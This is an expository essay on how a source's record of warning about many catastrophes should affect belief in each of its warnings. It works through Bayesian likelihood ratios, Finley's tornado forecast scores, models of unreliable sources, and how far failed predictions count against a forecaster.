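# Should a source's record of warning about many catastrophes change how far we believe each warning?

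## What the question is and how a warning counts as evidence

Some people and institutions regularly warn about catastrophes, events that would kill a large part of humanity or bring down its societies. Most warn about several. A single book may warn of nuclear war, engineered viruses and physics experiments, and a research institute may exist to look for dangers that nobody has yet named. Most of these events have never happened, so a listener can seldom check a warning against experience and has to decide how far to trust its source, meaning the person, group or institution that issues it. The listener can see what else the source has warned about. Whether, and how much, this record should count against the newest warning is a question about testimony (when another person's word is a reason to believe something) and about forecasting.

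The dispute typically begins with someone who warns that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, then that computers will fail at the turn of the millennium, then that self-replicating machines might consume the living world. None of this happens, so when the same person warns about something new, a listener who remembers the earlier warnings decides not to believe it. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes this listener's side in *What can we expect from the 2020s?*, where he lists the disasters he has "survived", including a third world war, a population bomb and the exhaustion of oil and minerals. The source's defenders reply that a mistake about computer clocks is no evidence about viruses. The two sides often misunderstand each other because the listener may have any of three complaints in mind.

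### Three complaints

The listener may mean that the source warns too readily. Pinker comes close to this in a 2018 newspaper essay, which describes scientists using their ingenuity to find ever more ways for the world to end. His example is the astrophysicist Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Hour* (2003) laid out about a dozen. A listener can make this complaint on the day the list comes out, even if no warning has failed, because it concerns how easily a danger gets onto the list.

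The listener may instead mean that the source has been wrong before. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) describes warnings about artificial intelligence as more woe from the people who brought us nuclear annihilation, the ozone hole and climate change. This complaint holds only if the same people gave all the warnings, and most of those who warned of nuclear war in the 1960s were not the ones warning about AI in 2023. The complaint fits the biologist Paul Ehrlich better. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the expectation of mass starvation in the 1970s, and he later became a chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter, according to a magazine essay, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Someone weighing the nuclear winter warning in the 1980s could fairly ask what the earlier forecast implied about Ehrlich's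 reliability.

The remaining complaint is that warnings of doom usually fail, whoever gives them, so it applies equally to a first-time warner and a habitual one. Palladium reviews a century of such warnings, from the fear after the First World War that new weapons would end civilisation to later fears of fallout, overpopulation and pollution. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay written to answer this argument, presents it as an induction: predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so claims of such risks are generally dubious. The essay grants that the argument is technically valid but calls it weak.

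Each complaint needs different evidence. To judge how readily a source warns, a listener has to know how it treats harmless things, including those it says nothing about. To judge the source's record, the listener needs the outcomes of its earlier warnings, and to judge warnings in general, the outcomes of everyone's. Only the general complaint can be made against a scientist who has issued one warning in forty years, about a kind of disaster that others have often warned of and nobody has seen.

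### Credence and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in rain tomorrow thinks rain one-fifth likely. Bayes' theorem fixes how a credence should change when evidence comes in, and its simplest form for this purpose uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

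The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test result, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003).

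Suppose a neighbour tells you she smells gas on the stairs. The building has a leak on 1 day in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. On a day with a leak, the chance that she warns you is 80%. On a day without one, the chance is 0.4%, because she may mistake the smell of drains or cooking for gas. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 0.4, or 200. The posterior odds are then 200 to 999, about 1 to 5, which is a credence of about 17%. Her warning is strong evidence, since it raises the credence more than a hundredfold, but a leak is still improbable.

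The complaints affect different parts of this calculation. A source that warns too readily has a high chance of warning when there is no danger, compared with the neighbour's 0.4%, and so has a small likelihood ratio. If a listener does not already know the two probabilities that make up the ratio, the source's past results are evidence about both. The general failure of warnings mainly affects the prior odds. It may also affect the likelihood ratio, because Palladium suggests that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and if the public wants warnings of doom, people will supply them whether or not there is a danger. A listener who lowers both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio because of the same history of failures risks counting that history twice.

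### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather forecasters have kept score of warnings for longer than almost anyone. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
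| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct silences) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A hit is a warning about a real danger, a miss is a real danger without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning without a real danger. Finley warned of 28 out of 51 real dangers, a hit rate of 55%.

There are two ways to express Finley's false alarms as a percentage. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which the source warned, which for Finley was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, from a training site for meteorologists, likens it to false positives on a medical test. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of the source's warnings that no event followed, which for Finley was 72 out of 100, or 72%. Both figures describe the same 72 mistakes, so whether Finley looks careful or alarmist depends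 on which one is used.

Bayes' theorem explains the gap. Finley's likelihood ratio was his hit rate divided by his false alarm rate, about 21. The prior odds of a tornado were 51 to 2,752, about 1 to 54. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 21 to 54, which equals the 28 to 72 in the top row of the table. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley just as skilful, his false alarm ratio would have risen to about 96% while his false alarm rate stayed at 2.6%. So a listener who knows only that most of a source's warnings were false alarms cannot tell whether the source is careless or the danger is rare.

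Specialists also mix the two up. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), meteorologists correct their own earlier article, which used "rate" where it meant "ratio". They also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms, and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions.

The proportion of correct forecasts does not help much in judging a source. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, as a critic pointed out, but would have missed all 51 tornadoes. A person who disbelieves every warning of catastrophe can build up an excellent record in the same way.

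Modern forecasters still accept many false alarms. According to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), the US National Weather Service aims to keep its false alarm ratio for tornadoes at or below 71%, which is almost exactly Finley's figure.

### Calibration and discrimination

A source can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to real threats than to unreal ones. DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide for weather modellers, explains that the hit rate and the false alarm rate together measure discrimination.

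A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell dangerous days from safe ones, or the reverse. Someone who gave every region a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time would have matched the overall frequency in Finley's data, but nobody could have used the forecasts to decide when to take shelter. Finley's own tornado forecasts, read as certainties, were badly calibrated, since only 28% of them came true. But when he forecast no tornado, one came less than 1% of the time, so his forecasts separated dangerous days from safe ones quite well.

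How a listener should discount a warning depends on whether the source has poor calibration or poor discrimination. A listener who took Finley's "tornado" to mean "a 28% chance of a tornado" would have corrected Finley's calibration and kept all the information in his forecasts. Poor discrimination can't be corrected this way. If a source is as likely to warn about a harmless thing as about a dangerous one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and its warning should neither raise nor lower the listener's credence in the danger.

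### Predictions and probabilities

A warning, as the term is used here, may state that a catastrophe will happen, or only that it is likely enough to deserve action. If 1980 passes without the catastrophe, the warning "This will happen by 1980" was false, but a source that said "This has a 3% chance of happening by 1980" should have expected that outcome in 97 cases out of 100.

If a source gives a catastrophe a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, we can compare the view that the chance really was 3% with the view that there was never any danger. The outcome had probability 0.97 on the first view and 1 on the second, so it multiplies the odds in the source's favour by 0.97, which hardly changes them. The same outcome would refute a flat prediction that the catastrophe would happen.

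The tornado table obscures this difficulty because it counts a danger as real only if a tornado came. A person who survives one round of Russian roulette was still in real danger. If we score warnings of a 3% risk by outcomes alone, a perfectly calibrated source will appear to raise a false alarm 97 times in 100. Pinker's list of survived disasters mixes predictions that a disaster will happen with warnings that it might. Mass starvation was predicted for the 1970s, but Pinker himself, later in the same essay, gives nuclear war "low but disconcerting odds" and says it would be foolish to push our luck indefinitely.

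A source whose warnings didn't come true may say that it gave each catastrophe only a small probability. One objection is that nobody can replay history thousands of times, so in Pinker's view a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 essentially expresses the assessor's subjective confidence. That seems right about any single probability, but a set of them can be tested. If a source gave a 3% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about nine should have happened, and if none did, its numbers were probably too high. For probabilities of one in ten thousand, there are too few cases to run this test, so the objection is strong there. The source must also have stated the probability when it gave the warning. If it said an event was certain and described it as "only a chance" after the date had passed, its warning still counts as a prediction that the event would happen.

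### Believing less and acting less

Suppose now that the neighbour is a nervous woman who smells gas on 4% of the days when there is none. Her likelihood ratio drops from 200 to 20, so the listener's credence after her warning should drop from 17% to about 2%. He should still ring the gas company, because the call takes a few minutes and a leak could kill everyone in the building. His decision should depend on his credence, the burden of the precaution and the size of the harm, so he may believe her much less and still act the same way.

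Critics sometimes suspect that an enormous stake is being used to make any probability, however tiny, seem to demand action, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. But it is ordinary to act on a probability of two per cent, and *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that such worries are unlikely to apply to risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

A listener can also have good reason to act less on a warning without believing it any less. Pinker points out that false alarms can be catastrophic, as when fears of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He adds that people have limited resources and can only worry about so much, so a long list of exotic dangers draws effort away from the unmistakable ones. These are serious reasons to choose carefully which warnings to act on, but they have no bearing on whether a given warning is true. Pinker concedes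 as much about the emotional toll of warnings, which he calls irrelevant if the risks are real.

### When the source's record stops mattering

All this assumes that the listener has little evidence besides the source's word, but often he has more. If he checks the stairs with a good gas detector, it hardly matters whether the neighbour is nervous or steady.

This relation is called screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a draft paper in philosophy, takes the term from Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time*. A fact C screens off another fact B from a claim A when B on its own raises the probability of A, so that Pr(A | B) > Pr(A), but makes no further difference once C is known, so that Pr(A | B and C) = Pr(A | C). In the example, A is the leak, B is the neighbour's warning and C is the detector reading.

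In a warning of catastrophe, the argument takes the place of the detector. A source's belief is evidence because sound arguments tend to persuade competent people, and its record is evidence of its competence. A listener who has the whole argument and can judge every step can assess directly whether it is sound, which the belief and the record indicate only indirectly. Palladium accepts something like this in granting that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which a listener should evaluate apart from the broader trend.

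Even a listener who can assess the argument for a warning usually has some use for the source's record. The listener sees the considerations the source chose to present, and a source with a good record is more likely to have looked for considerations that point the other way. Some steps in a technical argument also depend on a feel for the subject that takes years to acquire.

A listener who cannot follow the argument for a warning has much more reason to consider the source's record than one who can. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: how they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties such as credentialing bodies assess them, what interests and biases they have, and their track records. None of these requires the novice to settle the technical question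 himself. A physicist and a shopkeeper may therefore both reason well while discounting a habitual alarmist's warning about a collider by very different amounts.

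## Why warning about many things can weaken each warning

When a source first publishes a list of twelve dangers, a shopkeeper who can't follow the physics has only the length of the list to go on. How much he can learn from its length depends on what he already knew about the source and what else could have made the list long.

### When the listener knows the source's habits

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 things that somebody might seriously suspect of leading to catastrophe, 20 (2%) are real dangers and the rest are harmless. A selective source warns about 80% of the real dangers and 3% of the harmless things. An indiscriminate source warns about 90% of the real dangers and 60% of the harmless things.

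| | Selective source | Indiscriminate source |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warnings about harmless things | about 29 of 980 | 588 of 980 |
| All warnings | about 45 | 606 |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | about 27 | 1.5 |
| Credence after a warning | about 35% | about 3% |
| Credence after silence | about 0.4% | about 0.5% |

Sixteen of the selective source's 45 warnings are about real dangers, so one of its warnings should raise a listener's credence from 2% to about 35%. The indiscriminate source misses fewer real dangers, but only 18 of its 606 warnings are about real ones, so one of its warnings should raise the listener's credence to only about 3%. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, call this the classical way to treat a fallible source, and they note that good figures for both rates exist for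 many medical tests. Nobody has comparable figures for people who warn about catastrophes, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

The indiscriminate source issues 606 warnings, but only 20 real dangers exist, so at most 3.3% of its warnings can be right, even if it catches all 20. In general, the average credence that a source's warnings deserve cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of candidates it warns about. A listener can calculate this limit before any warning turns out right or wrong.

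But he needs to know what share of the things the source considered led to a warning, and a list of warnings shows only how many there were. The same twelve warnings could come from a source that considered only those twelve things or from one that considered 400. In the first case, the ceiling is 2% and the warnings are worthless as evidence. In the second, the share is 3% and the ceiling is 67%.

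Once the listener knows both rates, further warnings about unrelated matters should not change how far he believes the first one. Suppose the selective source warns about a virus, and he now gives that warning a 35% chance of being right. If the source then warns about an asteroid and a supervolcano, he should stay at 35% for the virus, because a false alarm rate of 3% already allows for the occasional unnecessary warning. A long list of warnings can therefore weaken each one only by changing what the listener thinks of the source's habits.

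The bottom row of the table shows that when the indiscriminate source looks at something and doesn't warn, credence should fall from 2% to about 0.5%, nearly as far as after silence from the selective source. Silence from a source that warns so readily is quite reassuring. Haenni and Hartmann describe an extreme case from computing, in which some fast tests for prime numbers always return "prime" for a prime number and sometimes return it by mistake for other numbers, so a result of "not prime" is conclusive. Silence from a source that never missed a real danger would likewise be conclusive, however many false alarms it raised.

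### The source that never warns

A source that never warns, like a forecaster who always says "no tornado", is just as uninformative as one that always warns. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, imagines a security guard who learns that every noise at night is the wind and stops getting up to look. A rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job as well. In another of Alexander's stories, a queen appoints scholars to watch a volcano that erupts in one year out of a thousand, and some of them secretly belong to a cult that always answers that it is not erupting. The cult members would give this answer whether or not an eruption was coming, so hearing it should leave the queen 99.9% confident that there will be no eruption, as she was before she asked. Alexander worries that she will hear several of them agree and become 99.999% confident.

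In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that such a rule has some value. A guard who thought every noise was as likely as not to be a robber would benefit from learning the rule. That is fair, but he needs to learn it only once. When someone dismisses a fortieth warning of catastrophe because such warnings are nearly always wrong, a listener who already knew the rule learns nothing about the fortieth danger.

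Mowshowitz also proposes that the queen keep track of how often the alarm *ought* to sound, and grow suspicious if too many years pass without one. The same test can be used to identify sources that warn too often and sources that warn too rarely. Among the 1,000 candidates above, a source with perfect judgement would warn 20 times, so 606 warnings count against a source, and so does giving none. The test is hard to apply to catastrophes because the source and its critic usually disagree about how many of the candidates are real.

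### When the listener does not know how reliable the source is

Most listeners know neither of the two rates. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have a simple model for this situation. They developed it for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and extended it to witnesses and other sources in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). When the model is applied to warnings, a reliable source warns about every real danger and nothing else, while an unreliable one warns at random, whether or not the danger is real. The listener doesn't know which kind he is dealing with.

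Suppose that any given danger has a 2% chance of being real, that the source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source warns half the time. The source now warns about danger A. This can come about in two ways:

- The source is reliable and A is real: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.
- The source is unreliable and the coin came up "warn": 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The total probability of the warning is 0.26. A is real in all of the first case and 2% of the second, so the probability that the warning is given and A is real is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. Dividing 0.015 by 0.26 gives a credence in A of about 5.8%.

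The warning also lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that the source is reliable, from 50% to 3.8% (0.01 divided by 0.26). The drop after a single warning is this large because a reliable source would have warned about A only 2% of the time, while an unreliable one would have done so 50% of the time.

Next the source warns about danger B, which has nothing to do with A and also has a 2% chance of being real. Both warnings together can again come about in two ways:

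- The source is reliable and both dangers are real: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002.
- The source is unreliable and the coin came up "warn" twice: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The two cases total 0.1252. A is real in all of the first case and in 2% of the second, which gives 0.0002 + 0.0025 = 0.0027. Dividing this by 0.1252 gives a probability of about 2.2% that A is real.

| Warnings about separate dangers | Chance that the source is reliable | Credence in danger A |
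|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 2.0% |

So the warning about B undoes nearly all the effect of the warning about A. This happens even though no warning has failed yet and B has no bearing on A, because the listener now thinks less of the source and gives less weight to what it told him earlier. This is a real argument for the critics of people who warn about many things, and it doesn't depend on any historical record.

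However many warnings the source adds, credence in A never drops below its starting value of 2%. It would fall below 2% only if the source warned more readily about harmless things than about real dangers. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a related model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere, that allows for such sources. In that model, reliability ranges from perfect accuracy down to "anti-reliability", where a claim is evidence for its opposite. A source that warns about everything isn't anti-reliable, because it warns as readily about real dangers as about harmless things.

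The result also depends on how often an unreliable source warns. Suppose it warned about only 1% of candidates, half as many as are real. One warning would then raise credence in A to 67%, and a second warning, about B, would raise it to 80%. In the model, another warning lowers trust only if unreliable sources warn about a larger share of candidates than are real. It is believable that an unreliable pundit with a weekly column would warn that often, but much less believable of an engineer who raised no alarms for decades and now raises two in a year.

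Bovens and Hartmann proved a closely related result for one instrument that tests two different predictions of a single hypothesis. A second positive reading can make the hypothesis less credible than it was after the first. They found this effect most widespread when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument would often read positive anyway, and when the predictions are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. The effect arises more easily with two unrelated dangers, because B being real would not make A more likely.

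They also proved that a second positive reading on the *same* prediction always raises credence in it. With the numbers used above, a source that warned twice about A would bring credence to 9.3%, so in the model, credence in A is higher when a source repeats that warning than when it also warns about something else. But the coin is a poor model of a person here. An unreliable instrument may well give a new random reading each time, but a crank who has warned about A once will do so again, so the repetition adds almost no evidence.

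### Judging a source by how plausible it sounds

In this model, the listener loses trust in the source because its claims seem improbable to him, before he knows whether they are false. One experiment by Collins and colleagues found a similar effect among 416 people who read short scenarios online. In one scenario, a nurse recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough, and later says that a new medicine, invented for the experiment, can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across all the scenarios, people who had first read an odd claim rated the later one 0.64 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had first read a sensible claim, even though nobody had told them that the odd claim was wrong. This loss of trust was modest, far smaller than the model's fall from 50% to 3.8%.

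It is less clear whether judging sources this way is wise. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of agents trying to find out whether a single claim was true. Some agents adjusted their trust in a source according to how well its reports fitted what they already believed. Others assumed that every source was right 66% of the time. The agents who adjusted their trust were hardly more accurate, and their groups split more often into members almost certain the claim was true and members almost certain it was false.

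The simulation involved only one claim, but the coin model shows how the same split could arise over a list of dangers. Suppose a second listener hears the same two warnings but initially believes each danger is 60% likely. He therefore expects a reliable source to warn quite often, so his trust rises from 50% to 55% and then to 59%, while the first listener's trust falls to 0.16%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. The first listener cannot then count his low opinion of the source as a separate reason to doubt the dangers, because that opinion came from his doubts.

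To avoid this circularity, he needs evidence about the source that doesn't depend on his own view of the dangers, such as the outcomes of earlier warnings or agreement from other people. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely, but regained trust as further positive reports came in. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) concerns a stronger claim, that several independent witnesses who agree on something odd may earn more confidence than witnesses who agree on something ordinary, because they would be unlikely to report the same oddity by chance. A strange item on a long list therefore deserves more credence if other people reached it independently, provided that they didn't all make the same mistake.

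### Probabilities in place of alarms

So far we have assumed that a source can only warn or keep silent, but many of the people whom critics accuse of warning about everything give probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, in the next hundred years. Its estimates include 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano, 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, and 1 in a billion for an exploding star.

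Counting every entry in Ord's book as a warning gives about a dozen warnings and makes him look much less selective than his estimates show him to be. His largest estimate is a hundred million times his smallest, and by giving asteroids one chance in a million, he is in effect telling readers to worry more about other risks.

The argument from the coin model is also weaker when warnings give probabilities. In that model, a reliable source would issue two warnings only if both dangers were real, which had a 1 in 2,500 chance. But a reliable source can give two dangers a 3% chance each whenever both deserve that estimate, and there may be plenty of such dangers. The second warning then gives the listener little reason to think worse of the source, though he should also remember that each warning is of only a 3% chance.

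An unreliable source could also choose its numbers carelessly, or even at random. Listeners might start by checking the figures they can. Astronomers have counted large asteroids and worked out their orbits, so if a source rated the chance of an asteroid impact at 1 in 10, listeners could tell it was wrong and reasonably trust its figure for pandemics less.

### Surveys and dismissed dangers

A building inspector reports forty faults in a year and a householder reports one because the inspector has looked at many more buildings, not because she is more excitable. Ord and Martin Rees both set out to survey the ways civilisation might end, and a survey of dangers will list several even if its author is hard to alarm. The length of the list then depends more on the task than on how readily the author sees danger.

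Surveyors also tend to examine possible catastrophes that somebody already had reason to suspect. If 10% of the candidates that reach them are real, rather than 2%, a selective source's warning should raise credence to about 75% instead of 35%. But a person who has agreed to write a book about catastrophes needs enough of them to fill it, and may include the last few only for that reason.

Knowing which dangers the surveyor examined and dismissed would help the listener most, because a record of dismissals can restore much of the credibility that a list of warnings takes away. In the coin model, a reliable source dismisses a candidate 98% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so each dismissal nearly doubles the odds that the source is reliable. After one warning, the listener's credence in A was 5.8%. If he learns that the source also examined five other candidates and dismissed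 them all, his credence should rise to about 55%. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumption that a reliable source never errs, but the direction of the change doesn't.

Dismissing a threat is evidence that a source is reliable only to the extent that an alarmist would have been tempted to warn about it. Dismissing something obviously harmless doesn't count, because an unreliable source would do so as readily as a reliable one. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is better evidence, since many readers who worry about the end of the world expect climate change to rank near the top. Ord still treats it as a serious problem, but ranks it well below engineered pandemics as a threat to humanity's whole future.

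The listener will usually hear about too few dismissals. Newspapers report that a scientist fears a new virus, but seldom that the same scientist looked at six others and dismissed them. If he judges the source by the warnings that reach him, he will overestimate the share of possible catastrophes it warns about, and he may set far too low a limit on how much evidence each warning can provide.

### Motives for warning

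Critics often suspect that a source warns because warnings bring attention or funding. Such a motive can greatly weaken a warning. Suppose that in one case out of five the selective source warns to get funding, whatever the evidence, and otherwise behaves as before. Its hit rate rises slightly, from 80% to 84%, but its false alarm rate rises from 3% to about 22%. Our credence in one of its warnings should then be about 7%, compared with 35% for a source without the motive.

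A source's motive matters only through its effect on these two rates. A listener who has already measured a source's false alarm rate, and then trusts the source even less because frightening books sell, counts the same fault twice. He may consider motive when he has no better evidence about the rates, but he should ask how it would affect what the source says about *this* danger. Someone with a grant for asteroid research has a reason to exaggerate the danger from asteroids and perhaps a reason to play down the danger from viruses.

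Some sources have reasons not to warn. Another of Alexander's characters is a weatherman in a port who never forecasts a hurricane, and the businessmen love him because he never tells them to cancel a voyage. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, analyse a market in which competent analysts and quacks both care about their reputations. In their model, making any prediction damages an analyst's reputation in the short run, while staying silent slowly improves it. A source in that position loses some reputation, at least in the short run, with each warning, which is a reason to take the warning more seriously. An author with a book to sell may instead benefit from giving warnings.

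Listeners who trust a source less the more warnings it gives add to the pressure on it to stay silent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that an expert who wants to seem accurate typically has a reason not to report his observations truthfully. If every extra warning reduces its credibility, a source with five well-founded worries may publish only two. Listeners then can't tell from the number of warnings whether a source with a short list is selective about dangers or protecting its reputation.

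A source with an obvious motive to exaggerate can still be informative when it compares dangers with each other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that an expert who would like to overstate everything can make credible comparisons, because ranking one item higher means ranking another lower. Someone who wants more money for preventing catastrophes in general gains little by ranking volcanoes above viruses. In an earlier article (2007), they found that a ranking becomes a more accurate guide to each item as the number of items grows, much as a pupil's rank in a large class can be a good guide to ability. So a longer list can make a source more useful, at least for deciding which danger to look at first. It is less help in deciding whether any of them deserves attention, since a source can rank dangers carefully even if none of them is real.

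### Whether the probabilities add up

When a source gives probabilities, a listener can check whether they are consistent. Suppose it lists ten independent risks and gives each a 10% chance of happening this century. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its figures imply about a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the source also says that civilisation will probably come through the century unharmed, at least one of its statements is wrong.

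The check works only if the risks refer to the same period and the source says how they are related. If ten catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one could be as low as 10%, if they would all happen together or not at all, or as high as 100%, if exactly one had to happen. Real risks often share causes. For example, a major war might bring both nuclear explosions and engineered viruses, which would make the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than if the risks were independent.

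Ord's estimates for individual risks are consistent with his total. The main ones are 1 in 10, 1 in 30, 1 in 50, another 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and three of 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent, these combine to about 18%, close to Ord's own total of 1 in 6, or about 17%. Rees put the odds that present civilisation would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. If a dozen equal and independent risks accounted for those odds, each would need a chance of about 5.6%. A reader can compare that figure with what the book says about each risk.

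A source can pass the consistency check and still be wrong, because it may exaggerate every risk and believe the resulting total. The total is still useful to a listener who has his own estimate of it. Suppose he is confident that the chance of at least one such catastrophe this century is at most 20%. If the source lists five equal and independent risks, he can give each no more than about 4.4%. With ten risks the limit is 2.2%, and with twenty it is 1.1%. Each time a risk is added, he must either lower his estimates for the others or raise his total. Which he should do depends on whether he has better evidence for the total or for the individual risks.

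## What a run of warnings without a catastrophe shows

Once the dates in a source's warnings begin to pass, a listener can compare the warnings with what happened. If the source gave a catastrophe a 3% chance and it didn't happen, that hardly counts against the source. But each further warning that passes without a catastrophe adds a little more evidence against the source, and a long enough run can count heavily.

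### The chance that nothing happens

Suppose a source warns about n unrelated dangers and gives each the same probability p. If its figures are right, each danger has a chance of 1 − p of not happening, and the chance that none of them happens is

(1 − p)^n

If a source warns of ten independent catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A sceptic who gave each a probability of zero would have put that chance at 100%. Ten warnings without a catastrophe therefore favour the sceptic by 1 to 0.35, or about 2.9 to 1.

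| Probability stated in each warning | Chance of ten failures if the source is right | How far ten failures favour the sceptic | Failures needed to favour the sceptic by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 | 114 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.9 to 1 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 to 1 | 4 |

The same ten failures strongly discredit a source that gave each catastrophe a 50% chance, but only slightly discredit one that gave each a 2% chance. A listener who started with even odds between the 2% source and the sceptic should now favour the sceptic by only 55 to 45. So a critic who lists ten failed warnings without saying how confident the source was about each omits the most important figure.

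When the probabilities are small, the strength of the evidence against the source depends roughly on their sum, which is the number of catastrophes the source should have expected. Fifty warnings at 2% and ten at 10% both add up to one expected catastrophe. If none happens, the evidence in both cases favours the sceptic by a little under 3 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the dangers are unrelated. If a war with a 10% chance of happening would have caused all ten, and nothing else could have caused any of them, the chance of ten failures would be 90% instead of 35%. Ten failures would then favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1.

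A sceptic who puts the probability of a catastrophe at zero also has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because no period without one can count against that estimate. A single catastrophe, however, would refute it.

### What to expect of the next warning

Most listeners can partly believe a source when judging its next warning. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the source's figures are right and that they are all ten times too high. Before he has seen any outcomes, he should give a warning stated at 10% a credence of 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%.

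Ten such warnings now fail. He can work out his credence in the eleventh as follows:

- If the source is right, the chance of ten failures is 0.9^10, or 0.349.
- If it overstates tenfold, each danger had a real chance of 1%, and the chance of ten failures is 0.99^10, or 0.904.
- Since he began with even odds, the probability that the source is right is now 0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.904), or about 28%.
- The eleventh warning deserves 0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 1%, or about 3.5%.

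| Probability stated in each warning | Credence in the first warning | Chance that the source is right after ten failures | Credence in the eleventh warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 45% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 28% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

These discounts are much smaller than we might expect from the habit of believing a source less after each failed warning. A listener who halved his credence after every failure would give the eleventh warning at 10% a credence of about 0.005%, roughly 650 times lower than the calculated value.

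The 50% source has lost nearly all its credibility, but the listener should still give its eleventh warning about a 5% chance, because the example assumes that the source overstates risks tenfold at worst. He might add the possibility that nothing the source warns about ever happens. If he initially considers the three possibilities equally likely, his credence in a warning stated at 10% falls from 3.7% to 1.9% after ten warnings without a catastrophe. For warnings stated at 2%, it falls only from 0.73% to 0.65%.

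Both versions assume that the source exaggerates every danger by the same factor and that the eleventh danger is like the first ten. The second assumption is often doubtful, because a person may be careless when judging the dangers of computers but careful when judging those of viruses.

### Which warnings may be counted

A listener should count a warning only as far as events have tested it. A warning whose date has passed counts in full, but one that covers a whole century counts only for the years that have gone by. Rees's 2003 book put the odds that civilisation would survive the century at no better than even. If we spread that risk evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of getting from 2003 to 2026 unharmed was about 85%. A sceptic who put the risk at zero would have given those quiet years a probability only about 1.2 times as high, and the gap is smaller if Rees expected most of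 the danger to come later. A record of warnings about human extinction can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

A warning that something will happen "sooner or later" can't be proved wrong, so it doesn't belong on a list of failures, but it can't earn the source much credit either. The listener can make it testable by asking what chance the source would give the event in any one year. If the answer is 1%, the chance of thirty years without the event is 74%, so such a run counts only mildly against the source.

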